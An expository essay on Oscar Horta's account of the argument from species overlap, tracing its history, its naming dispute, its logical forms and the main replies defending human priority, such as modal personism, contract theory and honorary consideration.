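# Oscar Horta on the scope of the argument from species overlap

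## The argument and its two names

The argument from species overlap concerns the moral line that most people draw between humans and all other animals. One takes a reason for drawing the line there and checks who falls on each side. Suppose someone holds that humans may use animals for food and experiments because animals lack language. Infants and some adults with brain injuries also lack language, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never acquire it. If lacking language is enough to justify using a pig, it also justifies using an infant. Hardly anyone accepts using infants this way, so lacking language cannot be enough to justify using the pig. The same problem arises for reasoning, planning, moral responsibility and the other criteria usually proposed. Many philosophers know the argument by an older name, the argument from marginal cases.

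The Spanish moral philosopher Oscar Horta sketched the argument in 2010, in the last pages of an article about the meaning of the word "speciesism". His 2014 paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, "The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap", is entirely about what the argument proves and which views it applies to.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from Horta's earlier article, *What Is Speciesism?* (2010), which defines speciesism as the unjustified worse consideration or treatment of those who are not classified as members of one or more particular species. The word "unjustified" makes speciesism wrong by definition, as sexism is. A clinic that offers gynaecological care only to women treats men differently, but nobody would call it sexist. So someone who thinks human interests count for more will say that this preference is justified, and therefore not speciesism,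 rather than say "I defend speciesism".

Anthropocentrism, in the same article, is the worse consideration or treatment of those who are not human, and this time Horta leaves "unjustified" out on purpose. The omission leaves a real question open, namely whether anthropocentrism is justified. The argument from species overlap is one of his two main grounds for answering no. (The other, the argument from relevance, holds that only the capacity to be harmed or benefited bears on who counts.)

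Richard Ryder, who coined the word "speciesism", thought that, strictly speaking, it should cover only those who appeal to species itself, not those who appeal to something like intelligence. Horta replies that a member of the Ku Klux Klan who despises black people for their supposedly less developed culture, and says that skin colour itself is irrelevant, is still a racist in the ordinary sense of the word. He sees no reason to define speciesism more narrowly than racism.

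A being has full moral consideration when its interests count for as much as anyone else's similar interests. This does not require identical treatment. Horta gives the example of two patients in equal danger, one with liver disease and one with a heart condition. A doctor who takes their interests equally seriously will give them different medicines. Full consideration for a hen would likewise be based on what hens need.

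Horta also uses the letter C for whatever supposedly entitles a being to this consideration. Defenders of anthropocentrism claim that only humans satisfy C, and that those who don't satisfy it may be treated worse than those who do. C might be a capacity, such as using language, or a relationship, such as the sympathy humans feel for one another. It might also be something nobody could check, such as belonging to a chosen species, or simply being human. The overlap argument applies to the versions of C that we can check.

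### From Porphyry to Pluhar

The earliest known version of the argument is probably by Porphyry, a Greek-speaking philosopher of the third century. Dombrowski (2022), in *Porphyry, the Argument from Species Overlap, and Rationality*, finds it in *On Abstinence*, a book-length letter urging Firmus Castricius, a former fellow student, to return to vegetarianism. Porphyry was arguing against the Stoics, who held that justice extends only to rational beings. He answered that many humans "live from sense alone", without intellect or reason. He thought it absurd to owe justice to them but not to the ox that ploughs, the dog that shares our food or the animals that give us milk and wool.

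Elsewhere in the work Porphyry attributes reason to animals, and scholars disagree about whether he meant it or was only using the Stoics' own standard against them. As Dombrowski points out, the overlap argument does not depend on the answer. It requires that some humans reason no better than some animals, however well those animals reason. It also does not imply that animals have duties, because the dispute is over whom we can wrong, not whom we can blame. People think it possible to wrong a baby, though they don't blame babies for anything.

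Horta also credits Porphyry, though he cites an earlier chapter of the same book, and adds that David Hume and Jeremy Bentham noticed in the eighteenth century that the proposed criteria do not separate humans from animals. The argument became prominent when animal ethics revived in the 1970s. Peter Singer gave it its best-known wording in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he wrote that any characteristic all humans have, some other animals will have as well. For example, all humans can feel pain, but so can other creatures, and although only humans can solve complex mathematical problems, not all humans can.

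Tom Regan gave a different version of the argument in 1978. He argued that if an animal and a human both lack reason and are alike in every other morally relevant respect, we have as much reason to believe that the animal has rights as that the human does. Evelyn Pluhar developed the argument further in the 1980s and 1990s, and Horta names her as the author who had examined the defences of human priority in the most detail.

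These versions differ slightly. Singer's sentence describes how traits are spread across species and doesn't by itself imply how anyone should act. Regan concludes that the animal and the human are on the same level, without specifying what that level is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* gives a version that concludes that we cannot justify denying animals direct moral status, because we cannot justify denying it to the humans who resemble them in the relevant way. A reader could accept Singer's observation and still reject this conclusion. Horta wrote the 2014 paper partly to clear up this confusion about what the argument proves and whom it challenges, according to *Species Overlap*, a summary of the paper by Faunalytics, an organisation that reports on research about animals.

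### Where the names come from

The name "marginal cases" came from Jan Narveson, who doubted the argument. His *Animal Rights* (1977) reviewed *Animal Liberation* and an anthology edited by Regan and Singer. In the Polish translation, *Czy zwierzętom przysługują prawa?* (1980), printed with his permission, Narveson proposes the name and explains that the argument applies general moral principles to atypical cases of humanity.

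*The argument from species overlap*, a page by the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, traces the name to the same review and adds that it is no surprise that a defender of speciesism coined it. That is a little unfair to Narveson. He agrees with Singer that membership of a biological species has no moral importance in itself, so he rejects speciesism on the narrow definition. He doubts that the argument gives animals a right to life, and he suspects that suffering matters more in a more developed mind. But he calls Singer's case against typical animal experiments crushing, and he thinks that utilitarians who follow his reasoning should at least try a vegetarian diet for a while. Whether he counts as a defender of speciesism on Horta's wider definition depends on whether his reasons for giving animals less are good, which is the point in dispute. He also explains that by "marginal" he meant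 atypical, which is no insult to the humans concerned.

Horta credits the name "species overlap" to Harlan Miller, who proposed it in 2002 in "A Terminological Proposal", published in the newsletter of the Society for the Study of Ethics and Animals. Ehnert (2002) was the first to follow, in *The Argument from Species Overlap*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech whose committee Miller chaired. The thesis defends the argument as sound and asks whether the rights theories of Regan and Pluhar or a form of utilitarianism deals best with its conclusion. S. D. Wilson also used the name in a 2005 article. By the time Horta adopted it, the term had a clear rationale and a small following, but it was far less common than its rival.

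### What is wrong with "marginal"

Horta mentions that some people may find the word offensive, but he sets that aside. He objects that the word confuses people about how the argument works.

The term "marginal cases" suggests that humanity has a core of those who reason and talk, and an edge of those who are less human. Someone who accepts this picture gives up, possibly without noticing, the premise the argument depends on, which is that the infant and the adult with a brain injury are as human as anyone else. If they were only partly human, the defender of anthropocentrism could reply that all *full* humans satisfy C, and there would be no overlap left to explain.

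The word also suggests rarity. Animal Ethics objects that the humans in question are numerous, which is plainly right, since every adult was once an infant. The logic does not depend on numbers, because a single human who fails C refutes the claim that all humans satisfy it. But numbers affect how people receive the argument, since a few strange exceptions are easier to dismiss than a stage of everyone's life.

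According to Faunalytics, Horta considers three things that "marginal" might mean in the 2014 paper: departing from a cluster of typical human features, such as walking on two feet or having an IQ within a certain range; having genetic information that differs from the human standard; or failing to satisfy the proposed criterion. He concludes that none of these would make it appropriate to call a human being marginal. This is firmer than his 2010 position, when he accepted that the third meaning would avoid the problem but thought confusion was still very likely.

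Dombrowski defends something close to that last reading. He says that nobody who uses the argument is claiming that infants are marginal humans. Infants look marginal only once someone adopts the Stoic standard of rationality, so he blames the standard. This fairly describes what careful users have meant, but it is less helpful to a reader who meets the phrase for the first time, and Dombrowski grants that the point is easily lost in heated debate. He calls "species overlap" the less controversial label but accepts either, and he offers a third, the "argument for moral consistency".

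Horta's most substantial objection concerns relationships. "Marginal cases" brings to mind people who lack some mental capacity, because those are the standard examples. But philosophers have also defended human priority by pointing to bonds of sympathy or solidarity among humans, or to the balance of power between them, and not every human stands in those relationships. Animal Ethics mentions orphans and elderly people whom nobody loves, and people living in slavery, who have no power against those who hold them. An articulate, healthy adult whom no one cares about is not a marginal case in any ordinary sense, but still fails a criterion of affection that many dogs meet. If the argument works against criteria based on capacities, it should also work against those based on relationships.

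According to Faunalytics, Horta thinks the old name is why philosophers overlooked this. There is some support for his view. Horta finds appeals to relationships in Spinoza, in the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, and in Hume, who both noticed the overlap and defended the relational view. Yet in 2004 the philosopher Mark Bernstein named such appeals "neo-speciesism", as if they were a recent development that needed separate treatment. But the old name may be a result of the focus on capacities more than its cause. Defenders of anthropocentrism have cited intellect and language most often, so an argument developed in reply to them would have concentrated on capacities whatever its name. There is still a practical case for "species overlap", because it describes members of different species meeting, or failing to meet, the same criterion, and this works equally well when the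 criterion is a relationship.

The older name is still used, mainly because people recognise it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it, and so do Bauer and Svolba in *Justice at the Margins*. In a footnote, they agree with Horta that appeals to privileged relationships are relevant and that "marginal" draws attention away from them, but they keep the term because it is more widely known. Their own essay shows why the choice of name is more than a matter of courtesy. They state the challenge as one about rationality, which is a capacity, but try to meet it with a theory on which an individual's rights depend on being related to persons in the right way. On Horta's account, that answer has to pass the same test as language did, which is whether every human stands in the relation and no other animal does.

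## What Horta says the argument proves

Horta claims less for the argument than many of its supporters do. He thinks it rules out certain combinations of beliefs about humans and animals but cannot by itself settle how we should treat either. This account of the 2014 paper draws on Faunalytics' summary and Horta's companion texts, chiefly *What Is Speciesism?* and *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies* (2010), a Spanish article on why the replies to the argument fail.

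### The premises

Animal Ethics, which refers readers to the 2014 paper for a detailed formulation, sets out the argument in three steps. With C as the proposed criterion, they amount to this:

1. We may deny full moral consideration to anyone who lacks C.
2. Some humans lack C.
3. Therefore, we may deny full moral consideration to those humans.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. If C is language or reasoning, some humans clearly lack it, so the only premise left to reject is the moral one. Most people would reject that premise rather than accept the conclusion.

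None of the three steps mentions animals. The argument bears on animals because people use the moral premise to defend how we treat pigs and hens, and they lose that defence once they give up the premise. It doesn't yet follow that pigs and hens count morally, because there may be other defences.

According to Faunalytics, Horta argues that someone who keeps the criterion must accept that we may treat the humans who fail it as we now treat animals, including using them for food. Horta says that anyone who drops it must give animals full moral consideration, which would mean ending all animal exploitation and recognising reasons to help animals in need. This second conclusion goes further than the three steps, because a defender who gives up language can still propose another criterion. It holds only if every replacement fails too, which is why Horta states the argument for C in general rather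 than for language alone.

The argument also applies to people who give animals' interests some weight. Horta believes that most people today hold a view of this sort, on which a pig's suffering matters because the pig can feel it, but less than a human's. Suppose someone says that a pig's pain has half the weight of an adult human's because the pig cannot reason. An infant cannot reason either, so the infant's pain would also have half the weight. Whether someone discounts animals' interests for lack of C or ignores them altogether, the same treatment would extend to humans who lack C.

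We could drop the discount and still favour a human in many conflicts. In *El fracaso*, Horta accepts that we may save a human with thirty years left to live rather than an animal who will die in thirty minutes anyway. Saving a human with half an hour left rather than an elephant with thirty years would, other things being equal, be anthropocentric.

### Two forms of the conclusion

Philosophers draw two conclusions from the overlap. In the biconditional form, the conclusion is that the animals are owed full consideration if and only if the humans who lack C are. The categorical form adds the premise that all these humans are owed full consideration, so its conclusion is that the animals are too.

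The labels seem to come from Evelyn Pluhar. Coggle's *Beyond Prejudice*, an unsigned set of reader's notes on her 1995 book, gives both labels with their premises, although such notes cannot establish that she coined them. Horta uses neither label in *El fracaso*, but his 2014 title is very close to that of Pluhar's chapter *The Scope of the Argument from Marginal Cases* (1995).

In the Coggle notes' version, beings who are alike in every important morally relevant respect have equal moral significance, and some animals are like the humans in question in those respects. This version compares whole beings, so an opponent can reply that the two are not alike because being human is itself a relevant respect. Tanner (2011), in *The Argument from Marginal Cases*, states the biconditional as the claim that either both groups are morally considerable or neither is, and then examines this objection.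 The three steps about C avoid comparing whole beings by applying the defender's own reason, that lacking C is enough to justify worse treatment, to everyone who lacks C. However, they test only one criterion at a time.

Horta's claim matches the biconditional form. According to a Faunalytics summary, he says the argument shows that no criterion of the relevant kind can justify disregarding animals without also justifying disregard for some humans. He says it does not prove that we must consider or treat humans or animals in any particular way. But the same summary also has him saying that the argument refutes the claim that we may treat those who fail the criterion worse than those who meet it. Taken alone, that would be a much stronger result, because it would make the moral premise false for everyone. The two statements are consistent if the refutation is aimed at people who already believe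 that no human should be disregarded, which is nearly everyone.

*El fracaso* supports this reading. Horta writes that two consistent positions remain: excluding the humans who lack C along with the animals, or giving up C. He grants that the philosopher Raymond Frey, who accepted the exclusion of some humans, applies his criteria coherently, and that we can fault Frey only by rejecting those criteria. The overlap gives Frey no reason to reject them, but it does give a reason to somebody who excludes pigs because they lack language and also believes that all children have equal worth.

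In *What Is Speciesism?*, Horta calls a premise "anthropocentric" if it actually favours humans over other animals, and "anthropocentrist" if people adopt it in order to favour humans, whether or not it does. "Only language users count fully" is usually anthropocentrist but not anthropocentric, because humans who don't use language wouldn't count fully either. For the same reason, Horta does not regard Frey's view as a form of anthropocentrism, although it may have started from anthropocentrist ideas.

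Other writers are similarly cautious. Ehnert concludes that some humans and some animals are "similarly morally significant", which leaves open how significant they are. Tanner, in *Marginal Humans, the Argument from Kinds and the Similarity Argument*, holds that defeating two common replies shifts the burden of proof to those who would grant moral status to all humans and no animals, but does not prove that animals have moral status.

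To get from the biconditional to the categorical form, one must show that the humans in question count. Most readers will grant this, so the argument persuades many people who never notice that they have supplied a premise. Pluhar, however, aimed to give the rights of these humans a secure basis, according to *Take note of the margins* (1996), a review of her book in Times Higher Education. Without such a defence, the categorical form depends on a conviction that is very widely shared but that Frey, for one, was willing to question.

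### Five kinds of defence

Horta sorts defences of anthropocentrism into five kinds, according to whether they offer any reason beyond being human, whether we can check who meets the criterion they propose, and whether that criterion concerns an individual's traits or relationships. He considers the list exhaustive, though a single theory may combine several kinds.

| What the defence appeals to | Example | Horta's answer |
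|---|---|---|
| Being human, with no further reason (definitional) | "Humans matter because they are human" | It begs the question |
| A trait we can check | Language, intellect, moral responsibility | Species overlap |
| A relationship we can check | Affection, solidarity, power | Species overlap |
| A trait we cannot check | A higher "ontological status" | It begs the question |
| A relationship we cannot check | Being the chosen species | It begs the question |

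To succeed, a testable criterion must be morally relevant, and all humans and only humans must satisfy it. The overlap argument addresses the second requirement, and Horta uses the argument from relevance to address the first. A criterion could be morally important and still fail the second requirement. For example, newborns don't have language, even if language is morally important.

Horta says that the three remaining kinds of defence beg the question because they point to nothing we can verify beyond species membership. This is a reasonable complaint about the definitional defence if its supporters mean it as an argument, but some don't. Cora Diamond and other philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein deny that we respond morally to people by checking them against criteria. Horta replies that their view still fits his scheme, since they mark off humans as important in a special way. He also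 wrote an article on definitional anthropocentrism, *Método y justificación en ética* (2007), directed against the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner.

The charge of circularity is less convincing against the untestable defences. Someone who believes on religious grounds that only humans have immortal souls has a reason distinct from the conclusion, even if nobody can check it. But it gives people who don't share that belief no reason to agree, and someone else could claim, with as much evidence, that hens have souls too. This lack of support is a serious weakness, but it does not make the defence circular. Either way, the overlap argument does not apply, because nobody can show that any human lacks a soul.

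### The extension to relationships

Horta tests relationships the same way he tests capacities. The hypothetical example below scores four individuals on one capacity and one relationship. The orphan is old enough to talk.

| | Uses language | Someone cares for them |
|---|---|---|
| An adult with family and friends | Yes | Yes |
| A loved infant | No | Yes |
| An orphan whom nobody loves | Yes | No |
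| A loved dog | No | Yes |

A language criterion excludes the infant along with the dog. Affection would include them both but exclude the orphan, so it fails to separate humans from animals, since some humans lack it and some animals have it. The orphan alone is enough for the three-step argument. The dog adds a further problem for the defender, whose own standard now requires full consideration for this dog, though not for a stray or a hen in a shed.

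Combining the criteria doesn't help. Requiring both includes only the adult, while accepting either includes all three humans but also the dog. Some philosophers use more elaborate combinations. As Horta reads T. M. Scanlon, a being counts if it has certain capacities or belongs to the human species. This includes every human and excludes the dog, but the infant qualifies only because it is human. Others, including Carl Cohen and Roger Scruton, favour those who stand in certain relationships to individuals with the right capacities. If the relationship is affection, this includes a dog whose owner can talk.

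A defender of the relational view also has to say whether an individual must feel solidarity or receive it. Horta observes that many humans have no sympathy or solidarity for the rest of humanity, and that many have nobody who cares for them. Requiring individuals to feel solidarity would exclude callous adults and newborns, while requiring them to receive it would exclude people nobody cares for. A weaker requirement is that people would *normally* feel sympathy for the individual if they met. This probably covers an orphan nobody cares for, but plenty of people would feel the same about an injured dog.

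Using power as the criterion gives even worse results. Animal Ethics describes a view on which humans must respect one another because they are about equally strong. On that view, people held in slavery would lose their claim to respect because someone had overpowered them, just when they most need it.

Mark Bernstein and Dale Jamieson distinguish "absolute" speciesism, on which everyone should favour a given species, from the more modest "indexical" speciesism, on which only members of that species should. A defender of the indexical view could compare humans to parents, who may put their own child first without claiming that the child matters more from everybody's point of view. Horta points out that indexical views always rest on a relationship. If the relationship is affection or solidarity, the orphan is still a counterexample. If it is shared species membership, every human has it,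 so the overlap argument cannot provide a counterexample.

### A testable criterion that fits every human

The same difficulty arises with "has human parents", which at first sight is the kind of criterion Horta says does not exist. We can test for it, with DNA if necessary, and every human alive today meets it, while no pig or dog does.

Horta has an answer because he limits his conclusion to criteria that are both non-definitional and testable. The two limits are easy to confuse, and Faunalytics describes a non-definitional criterion as one that "therefore can be proved". But having a soul does not mean the same as being human, and nobody can test for it. Human parentage is easy to test for, but it may just be another way of describing species membership.

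Strictly speaking, having human parents is different from being human. Wherever we draw the line in evolution, the first humans had parents who were not human, and a child grown from synthetic DNA might be human without having parents in the usual sense. But these cases don't help people who cite human parentage, because hardly anyone would think that the synthetic child counted for less. This suggests that they are really relying on the child's being human.

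It also matters whether the defender can explain why parentage is important. A defence is definitional, in Horta's sense, when it offers no further argument, so a defender who says only "because her parents are human" has given a definitional defence. Most of the reasons one might add are open to the argument from species overlap again, because they don't apply to all humans. For example, the defender might appeal to parents' love for their children or to children's ability to learn to reason, but some parents don't love their children and some children never learn to reason. Kinship is a better candidate, since all humans are related. But kinship comes in degrees, and chimpanzees are also our relatives, so the defender would need to explain why only kinship within the species counts.

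The restriction is therefore defensible, but Horta's claim depends on it. The claim that no testable criterion picks out all humans and only humans is true only if "definitional" covers biological stand-ins for being human, such as parentage or a human genome, as well as the bare statement that someone is human. The overlap argument provides no counterexample to the view that these facts matter in themselves. That view needs a different reply, about whether species is morally relevant.

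### Differences among humans

Animal Ethics pairs the overlap argument with a related one, the argument from differences among humans. If those with greater intellectual capacities deserved better treatment, some humans would deserve better treatment than others, because humans differ in these capacities. Einstein's interests would count for more than an average physicist's, and whenever two people's interests conflicted, the more intelligent person's would prevail. The same reasoning applies to any capacity that comes in degrees, including skill with language and the ability to respect others.

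This argument does not depend on anyone lacking the capacity altogether. It would still work if all humans were healthy, articulate adults and there were no infants or people with brain injuries to use as examples in the overlap argument. It also applies to most readers personally, since almost everyone is less able than somebody else.

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Challenges to Human Equality*, makes a similar distinction between two problems. His "separation problem" is to find a morally significant intrinsic difference between all humans and all animals. His "equality problem" is to explain how all humans can be equals when the psychological capacities of some are no higher than those of certain animals. The separation problem is close to Horta's, except that the word "intrinsic" excludes relationships. The equality problem has the same target as the argument from differences,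 but McMahan raises it by pointing to the humans with the lowest capacities, while Animal Ethics also points to those with the highest.

Animal Ethics concludes that people who treat animals worse because of their capacities cannot defend equal treatment for all humans. This is too strong as a claim about the argument from differences alone. A defender of anthropocentrism can treat the capacity as a threshold above which everyone counts equally, so Einstein and the average physicist have the same status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes threshold views as widely held and defends a version on which crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference, while large differences in status depend on how far beings are from it. On that version, a human just above the threshold and an animal just below it would have fairly similar status, so it does little to support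 anthropocentrism.

A sharper threshold would keep able adults equal and far above the animals, but infants would fall below it, so the overlap argument would still apply to them. If the defender lowers the threshold until every infant passes, many of the animals it was supposed to exclude will pass too.

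## Attempts to include every human and no other animal

Anyone who wants to include every human and exclude every other animal must explain why humans who do not meet criterion C should still be protected. They can look for a feature that gives these humans moral standing of their own. Or they can concede that these humans have no such standing and protect them for the sake of people who have it, which Horta calls honorary consideration.

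### What is normal for the species

The libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan compared humans who lack moral agency to broken chairs. A broken chair is still a chair, not a monkey or a palm tree. Likewise, someone in a coma still belongs to a kind whose members are generally moral agents, and Machan thought it sensible to assign rights by kind. Carl Cohen similarly says, in a passage that Bauer and Svolba quote, that the capacity for moral judgment is not a test to give to humans one by one. A New York appeals court reasoned the same way in 2014, when it refused to give a chimpanzee the rights of a person because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. The judges acknowledged that some humans are less able to bear them too, but replied that humans "collectively" can.

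This view has some merit, since laws often go by category, as when they let people vote at eighteen without testing anyone's judgment. But a voting age is a convenient substitute for a test that would be expensive and open to abuse. It doesn't show that maturity belongs to age groups rather than to individuals. The chair example doesn't help much either. A broken chair is still a chair, just as a person in a coma is still human, but we decide whether to sit on a chair by looking at its condition.

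James Rachels objected in 1989 to the view that we should treat individuals according to what is normal for their species. He argued that it would require us to bar from university a chimpanzee that had somehow learned to read and write, even if it wrote good essays, because reading is not normal for chimpanzees. A defender could answer that an individual qualifies through either its own abilities or those typical of its species.

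Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, gives a counterexample to this answer. In it, gene editing splits humanity into two groups, A and B, which can no longer interbreed and so count as separate species on a standard biological definition. Coincidental mutations then leave every A-human in the next generation, and a few of the B-humans, with a severe cognitive impairment. The impaired A-humans now belong to a species whose typical members cannot reason, so they would have a lower status than B-humans with the same impairment. Allowing individuals to qualify through their own abilities doesn't help, because none of the impaired humans have the required abilities.

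Even if rights should be assigned by species, other species might qualify. In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2025) proposes that the law should give animals rights according to their species. He offers this as a practical compromise between tying rights to individual capacities, which endangers the most vulnerable humans, and reserving rights for humans, which ignores animals whose interests are similar to ours. His approach protects humans in the way Machan wanted, but also allows other animals to have rights.

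Roderick Long tried to explain why a missing capacity should matter more in a human than in a cow. He says that something is wrong with a human reduced to the mental level of a cow, but not with the cow itself. The human has a "blank spot" where her agency is supposed to be, and somebody else can step into it and act on her behalf. But people can also act on behalf of a cow, by looking after her food and safety. The only difference is that the human was supposed to be able to reason, so the argument again relies on the species norm.

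Bauer and Svolba discuss a related idea, the appeal to misfortune. We pity a human who will never be able to reason, but we don't pity a mouse for the same inability. They think there is something right about this, but that it can't support a difference in moral status. A painful experiment would make life worse for both, and being unlucky does not in itself give someone a claim to special respect. Adding that it is wrong to exploit someone's misfortune doesn't explain the difference either. If it appals us that a researcher who sincerely regrets a patient's condition would make the best of it by testing drugs on her, Bauer and Svolba argue, this is because we already believe that she has rights, which don't come from her misfortune.

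### Modal personism

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, appeals to what someone could have been rather than what they were supposed to be. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Kagan (2015) argues that most people who favour humans are not speciesists. They care about persons, meaning beings who are rational and self-conscious. In a lecture version, described in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he notes that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. Kagan also gives weight to "modal persons", who are not persons but could have been. On this view, which he calls modal personism, a human counts for more than a dog with similar mental capacities because she could have been a person and the dog could not. Kagan says he is not confident that anyone can defend the view adequately.

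He developed the view in a 2019 book, *How to Count Animals, more or less*. As Lloyd explains it, an individual's status depends on the capacities she has, those she stands to acquire and those she could have had. Newborns have status largely because of the capacities they stand to acquire. An adult with a brain injury has it because she would be a person today if she had avoided the accident. Capacities an individual could have had count for less the more the world would have to differ for her to be a person. A dog could be a person only in a world where, say, genetic treatment for dogs was widespread, so its claim to status on this basis is very weak. The impaired A-humans keep a high status because they would have been persons without the mutations.

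Kagan defends a mild form of human priority. He holds that the pain of a person, or of a modal person, counts for more than a similar pain in an animal. DeGrazia (2016) notes in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* that Kagan nevertheless considers most of our harmful treatment of animals unjustified.

Jaquet sides with the critics of modal personism in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (he reuses Kagan's title), because the view has implausible results for humans who are not modal persons and for animals who are. DeGrazia illustrates the problem for humans with two infants born without cerebral hemispheres, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of its genes. Many philosophers think that nobody could have existed with a very different genome. If they are right, only the first infant could have been a person, so under modal personism only the first has the higher status,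 although neither will ever be conscious.

Kagan doubts that our genes are essential to us in this way. But according to McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'*, Kagan accepts that a human who truly could not have been a person would rank no higher than an animal with comparable capacities. McMahan thinks there are many such humans. On his theory of identity, we are essentially conscious beings, so nothing that never becomes conscious could have been one of us. Most severely impaired humans lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious, and they too could not have been persons. McMahan admits that this theory is controversial.

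On the animal side, McMahan imagines a gene sequence that makes new tissue grow in a dog's brain, so that over several years it becomes a person much as a child does. Once vets offered such a treatment, a dog that missed it could have been a person. As DeGrazia points out, it would then outrank any human whose genes had ruled out personhood from the start. Kagan can say that the dog's claim stays weak while the treatment is rare. But then the status of untreated dogs would rise as more vets adopted the treatment, though the dogs themselves had not changed. Lloyd argues that a version without degrees would be stranger still, because at some point treating a few more dogs would suddenly raise the status of all the rest.

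Kagan might accept these results, but he would still have to explain why it matters what someone could have been. He suggests that we reasonably feel more regret about a good that nearly happened than about one that was never likely. DeGrazia replies with the example of a kicker in American football who misses a field goal he could easily have made. His supporters may bitterly regret the miss, but the team still gets no points.

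Lloyd considers, on Kagan's behalf, the defence that bad luck should not be able to take away someone's moral status. He tests it by comparing two poor children, one whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but it would be odd to think that this gives it a stronger claim to help. The defence also doesn't explain why luck can raise an individual's status a great deal but cannot lower it. If a genetic fluke gave a dog the mind of a typical human, Kagan would rightly give the dog the status that goes with such a mind.

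Other philosophers have also raised doubts about modal personism. Kagan hoped to go beyond "brute intuition" in explaining why modal personhood matters, but Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone can. In *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, Doran Smolkin defends what he considers the best version of the view, then raises problems that he finds harder to answer. Lloyd thinks the difficulty is general. If status depends on the capacities individuals actually have, some humans will have the same status as dogs, but if it depends on something remote enough from those capacities to avoid this, it is hard to see why that thing should matter.

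### Recognition and the social contract

Bauer and Svolba also rely on what could have happened, but in a different way. They use John Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Since each of them might turn out to be anyone, self-interest leads them to protect everyone they might be. Bauer and Svolba say that the resulting contract covers everyone in whom these people can recognise themselves.

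People recognise themselves in others in two ways. An Egyptian pharaoh can imagine a slave's life from the inside, or he can reflect that he would have been a slave if he had been born to other parents. Bauer and Svolba think that imagination fails with both cats and humans who cannot reason, because we only ever picture a rational mind in their bodies. But each of us can think that a car crash or a slightly different set of chromosomes would have put us in such a human's position, while no small change would have made us cats. The contractors therefore have a selfish reason to give rights to all humans and no such reason to give them to cats.

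The account has advantages over the appeal to misfortune. It explains why a near miss should count, since people insure themselves against things that could easily happen to them. It isn't biased towards our species, because it would also cover intelligent Martians. Bauer and Svolba also limit it to justice. They believe we have other moral duties to animals because animals can suffer, and that these duties alone make much of what we do to them wrong.

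They expect the objection that none of us could have been a non-rational human, because we are essentially persons. They answer that the organism that became me could have become a brain-dead infant instead, and that I would reasonably want it protected whether or not it would have been me. They also address their account only to people who already accept a social contract between essentially rational selves. This is fair, because the overlap argument challenges those people.

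The enhanced dog is still a problem for this account. A dog that had become rational could reflect that a mix-up at the vet's would have left it unenhanced, and so recognise itself in ordinary dogs. Bauer and Svolba already accept that rational animals belong within the scope of justice, so they would have to let such a dog behind the veil, and ordinary dogs would then get rights. If the account covers every human and no other animal today, it does so only because no such dog exists.

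It is also unclear why the veil should hide from contractors whether they can reason but not whether they are human. Mark Rowlands, another contract theorist, thinks contractors can worry about turning out to be animals, since there is something it is like to be one. Bauer and Svolba reply that we cannot coherently imagine being an animal. But they concede the same about being a human who cannot reason, so the exclusion of animals depends entirely on how easily we could have been one or the other.

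### Honorary consideration

In the second part of *El fracaso*, Horta examines replies that protect the humans who lack C only for the sake of people who have it.

The simplest version appeals to affection. Narveson thought it virtually certain that somebody would have a "sentimental interest" in these humans. Leslie Francis and Richard Norman argued in 1978 that killing a baby causes other people great suffering, which is an indirect reason not to do it but an extremely powerful one. This covers a great many cases, since nearly every infant has someone who would grieve. Horta sets out the argument in five steps, where P is the capacity that supposedly matters:

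1. We may deny moral consideration to those who lack P.
2. Animals and some humans lack P.
3. Denying consideration to animals does not affect the humans who have P.
4. Denying consideration to the humans who lack P does affect the humans who have it.
5. Therefore, we may deny consideration to animals but not to any human.

Step 4 fails for the same unloved orphans who are counterexamples to a criterion of affection, and for children whose parents want to exploit them. Francis and Norman doubt that a baby would go long without someone becoming attached to it, but they admit that until then the usual indirect reasons would not apply. Step 3 fails too, because people also grieve for animals.

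Rawls gave a related answer when he assumed that the people who make the contract care about their descendants. Horta objects that this assumption does not cover children conceived from the eggs and sperm of donors who never learn of them. Somebody could create such children to use as slaves or as a source of organs, and no contractor would be concerned for them.

Peter Carruthers instead argues that if we denied rights to humans who aren't rational agents, we might start down a slippery slope and end by abusing some who are, because there is no sharp boundary between a baby and an adult, or between a normal old person and someone who is severely senile. H. J. McCloskey had said in 1965 that attributing rights to everyone born of human parents might be a useful lie. *The Argument from Marginal Cases and the Slippery Slope Objection* (Tanner 2009) is about this type of reply.

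Horta answers that we can easily tell that a newborn is not a rational agent. But one clear case doesn't settle Carruthers's worry, which is about where people would stop once they had begun excluding humans. Horta's stronger point is that the protection would disappear in a society that could judge everyone's capacities accurately and honestly, yet most of us think it would be just as wrong there to use people with severe cognitive disabilities as resources.

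Carruthers also argues that most people could not bring themselves to obey a rule that let others use these humans, so adopting one would threaten social stability. That is probably true, but Horta points out that Carruthers works hard to persuade people that their concern for animals is mistaken, and makes no such effort with those who believe that every human counts, although his theory implies that they are mistaken too. Stability is also a poor guide to justice. The social order of ancient Athens depended on slavery, and hardly anyone now thinks that this justified slavery.

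Angelika Krebs uses an argument from brutalisation to justify protecting people with permanent and severe cognitive disabilities. She claims that killing a being with a human face weakens our inhibition against killing other humans far more than killing animals does. Horta does not dispute this psychological claim, but replies that if we found a way to avoid the effect, her argument would not rule out using these people for any purpose.

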